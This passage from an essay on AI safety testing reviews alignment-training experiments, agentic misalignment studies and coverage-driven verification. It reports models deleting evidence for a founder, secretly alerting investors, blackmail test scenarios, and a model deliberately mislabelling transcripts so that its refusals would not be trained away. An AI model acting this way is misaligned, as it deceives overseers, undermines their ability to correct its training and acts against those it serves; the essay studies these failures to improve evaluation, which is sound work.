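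In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* had reported a similarly disappointing result. Researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose to behave well, including why they reject the alternative. They trained a second copy on documents about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code. On multiple-choice questions much like the documents, the copies ranked as expected. On most conversation tests, the first two did about equally well, and on tests with tools, the three did not differ significantly on average.

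Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefit of their documents lasted through later training. One likely reason is that their later training also rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI left out safety training to measure the effect of the documents alone. The two sets of documents also differed. Reading about good behaviour seems to help most when later training reinforces it, as Baines and colleagues also concluded.

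It is less clear that the reasons themselves make models behave safely. Khursheed and colleagues wrote three constitutions with the same five rules. One gave no reasons, one said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and one derived four of the rules from the fifth, loyalty to America. The resulting models differed little on tests of honesty and misconduct. On a test from the same family as Anthropic's blackmail scenario, the first two models misbehaved somewhat more often than the original model, and the third misbehaved about as often as the original.

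This counts against the idea that any reason is better than none. But the reasons were odd. The third constitution tells the model to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. A model that learned to avoid harm because harm makes people suffer might do better in a new situation. The experiment also used one small model and trained it once per constitution, so it can't rule out a modest benefit.

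### Old tests and new failures

The blackmail scenario is now a poor test of new models because developers know it well. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran it along with a corporate espionage scenario and found no harmful action in 48 runs across four models. The paper attributes this to how long the scenarios have been public, and calls for harder and less familiar ones. Even if the 48 runs were a random sample from a wider set of situations that tempt models to cause harm, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate across that set would be about 6%.

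Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for less familiar failures. They ran recent models in invented workplaces and read the transcripts for serious misconduct. In one scenario, the founder of a failed company asks an AI to tidy up a file that records a suspicious payment to the founder. Some models removed the evidence. Others refused, and a few warned the investors without telling the founder. Because the researchers deliberately searched for failures and ran each scenario only 20 times per model, the results show that such failures exist but not how common they are.

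In another experiment, good values seem to have caused the failure. They asked models to judge whether an AI had followed its operator's instructions. In every transcript, the AI had refused on ethical grounds, for instance because the operator wanted help with mass surveillance, so the correct label was "non-compliant". Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74% of the time when told that developers would use the "non-compliant" label to train such refusals away, but only 3% of the time when told that the "compliant" label would have that effect. Some of its written reasoning included the concern that an honest label would discourage AIs from refusing harmful requests.

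Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts involving causes that Claude tends to care about, so other models' lower error rates don't prove those models are more reliable. Still, a model can have sound principles and apply them wrongly in a situation its developers didn't foresee. A stricter definition of "non-compliant" brought the error rate down sharply, but the researchers could write one only after they had found the problem.

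### A map borrowed from self-driving cars

Engineers who test self-driving cars have the same difficulty. A car needs to cope with a child running out from behind a van in heavy rain, and nobody can list every such situation. The engineers use coverage-driven verification. They choose dimensions, such as weather, type of road and the behaviour of other drivers, and divide each into a few values. They then run many simulated drives and record how often each combination came up and how often the car failed in it. They give more attention to combinations with little testing or many failures, and revise the map of combinations as they learn.

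Some people in that industry propose the same approach for alignment. For requests to an assistant, the dimensions could be subject, urgency, language, style, missing information, and whether the model has tools. Because the map doesn't weight requests by how often users send them, an emergency gets as much testing as a question about crosswords.

The map doesn't have to include every combination. With six dimensions of five values each, there are 15,625 full combinations, and testing each one 20 times would take 312,500 conversations. But there are only 375 pairs of values from different dimensions, and each conversation covers 15 of them. If a program picks the values at random, 500 conversations will cover each pair about 20 times on average.

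The table shows how well those 500 conversations would cover a failure that occurs only when several particular features come together:

| Features that must coincide | Average number of conversations with all of them | Chance that none has them |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 20 | almost 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 45% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 85% |
| 6 | 0.03 | 97% |

Failures that depend on three features would usually show up. If the model always failed when three particular features occurred together, it would fail in about 4 of the 500 conversations, or under 1%. But any two of those features occur together in 20 conversations, and the model would fail in about a fifth of these, which should be enough for somebody to notice. Failures that depend on five or six features would probably be missed. Abstractive red-teaming, which searches for combinations that cause failures, is better suited to finding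 those.

The main objection to such a map is that nobody knows which dimensions it should have. Roads, weather and traffic are physical, and engineers have decades of accident reports to learn from, but language has no such obvious structure. Before Claude Opus 4.5 treated a message about a child locked in a room as a riddle, few people would have included "sounds like a riddle" as a dimension. A map is also a kind of fixed category list, and the people who write it can leave things out. A map with a dimension for tools would have shown the gap in Claude 4's safety data, but anyone who thought to include that dimension would probably have noticed the gap without the map.

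Supporters can reply that the map is supposed to change. Each failure that the current dimensions don't explain suggests a new dimension, and adding a seventh wouldn't reduce the testing of existing pairs, because every conversation takes a value on all seven. This is reasonable as long as developers keep finding unexplained failures through complaints, random samples of the log, a search like the one Lynch and colleagues made, or other sources outside the map, because thinking harder about the map won't reveal everything it leaves out.

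Another difficulty is that if the developer uses one map for both training and testing, the model may do well on everything on the map and badly elsewhere, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did after training on imitation blackmail scenarios. Holding back random conversations for the test wouldn't reveal this, since they would be too similar to the training data. The developer would have to hold back whole values, such as one language or one subject, as Jagadeesh and colleagues did when they kept health and science out of the training and then tested on health.

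Coverage maps are also better suited to accidents than to attacks. An attacker looks for a combination where the model fails and uses it repeatedly, so a low average failure rate gives little protection. A parent whose child has swallowed tablets isn't looking for a weakness in the model, so for emergencies like this it makes sense to measure failure rates across the map and work on the highest ones first.

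Those who favour teaching principles and those who favour listing scenarios disagree less than it seems. Kutasov and colleagues say that no one can train on every scenario, but also that there are fairly simple ways to improve the coverage of safety data, and that teaching principles together with examples seems to work best. Coverage-driven verification doesn't try to list every scenario either. The two sides still disagree about how much effort should go into finding gaps and how much into training that might make the gaps harmless.

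### A direct test

None of these experiments measured whether examples of a rare emergency improve a model's answers to it. A developer could test this with the same 60 kinds of poisoning, drawn from a poisons centre's records, that would be used to test a generator. The developer would train one copy of a model on general principles, and a second on the same principles plus good examples of 30 of the 60 kinds, chosen at random. A third copy would get neither. All three would then answer messages about all 60 kinds, worded the way worried people write. Toxicologists would grade the answers without knowing which copy wrote them.

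If the first copy did as well as the second, examples would be unnecessary for poisonings, and losing such requests from a category list would matter little for training. If the second did better only on the 30 kinds it had practised, each kind would need its own examples, and the model would not learn to handle kinds missing from the list. If it did better on all 60, a few examples from each broad area would be enough. The comparison would also show whether practising 30 kinds made the model worse at the others, as happened with the fictional programming language.

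To show with 95% confidence that a copy answers fewer than 1% of such messages badly, the toxicologists would have to grade about 300 of its answers and find no bad ones. That makes about 900 answers for the three copies, or 15 per kind of poisoning.
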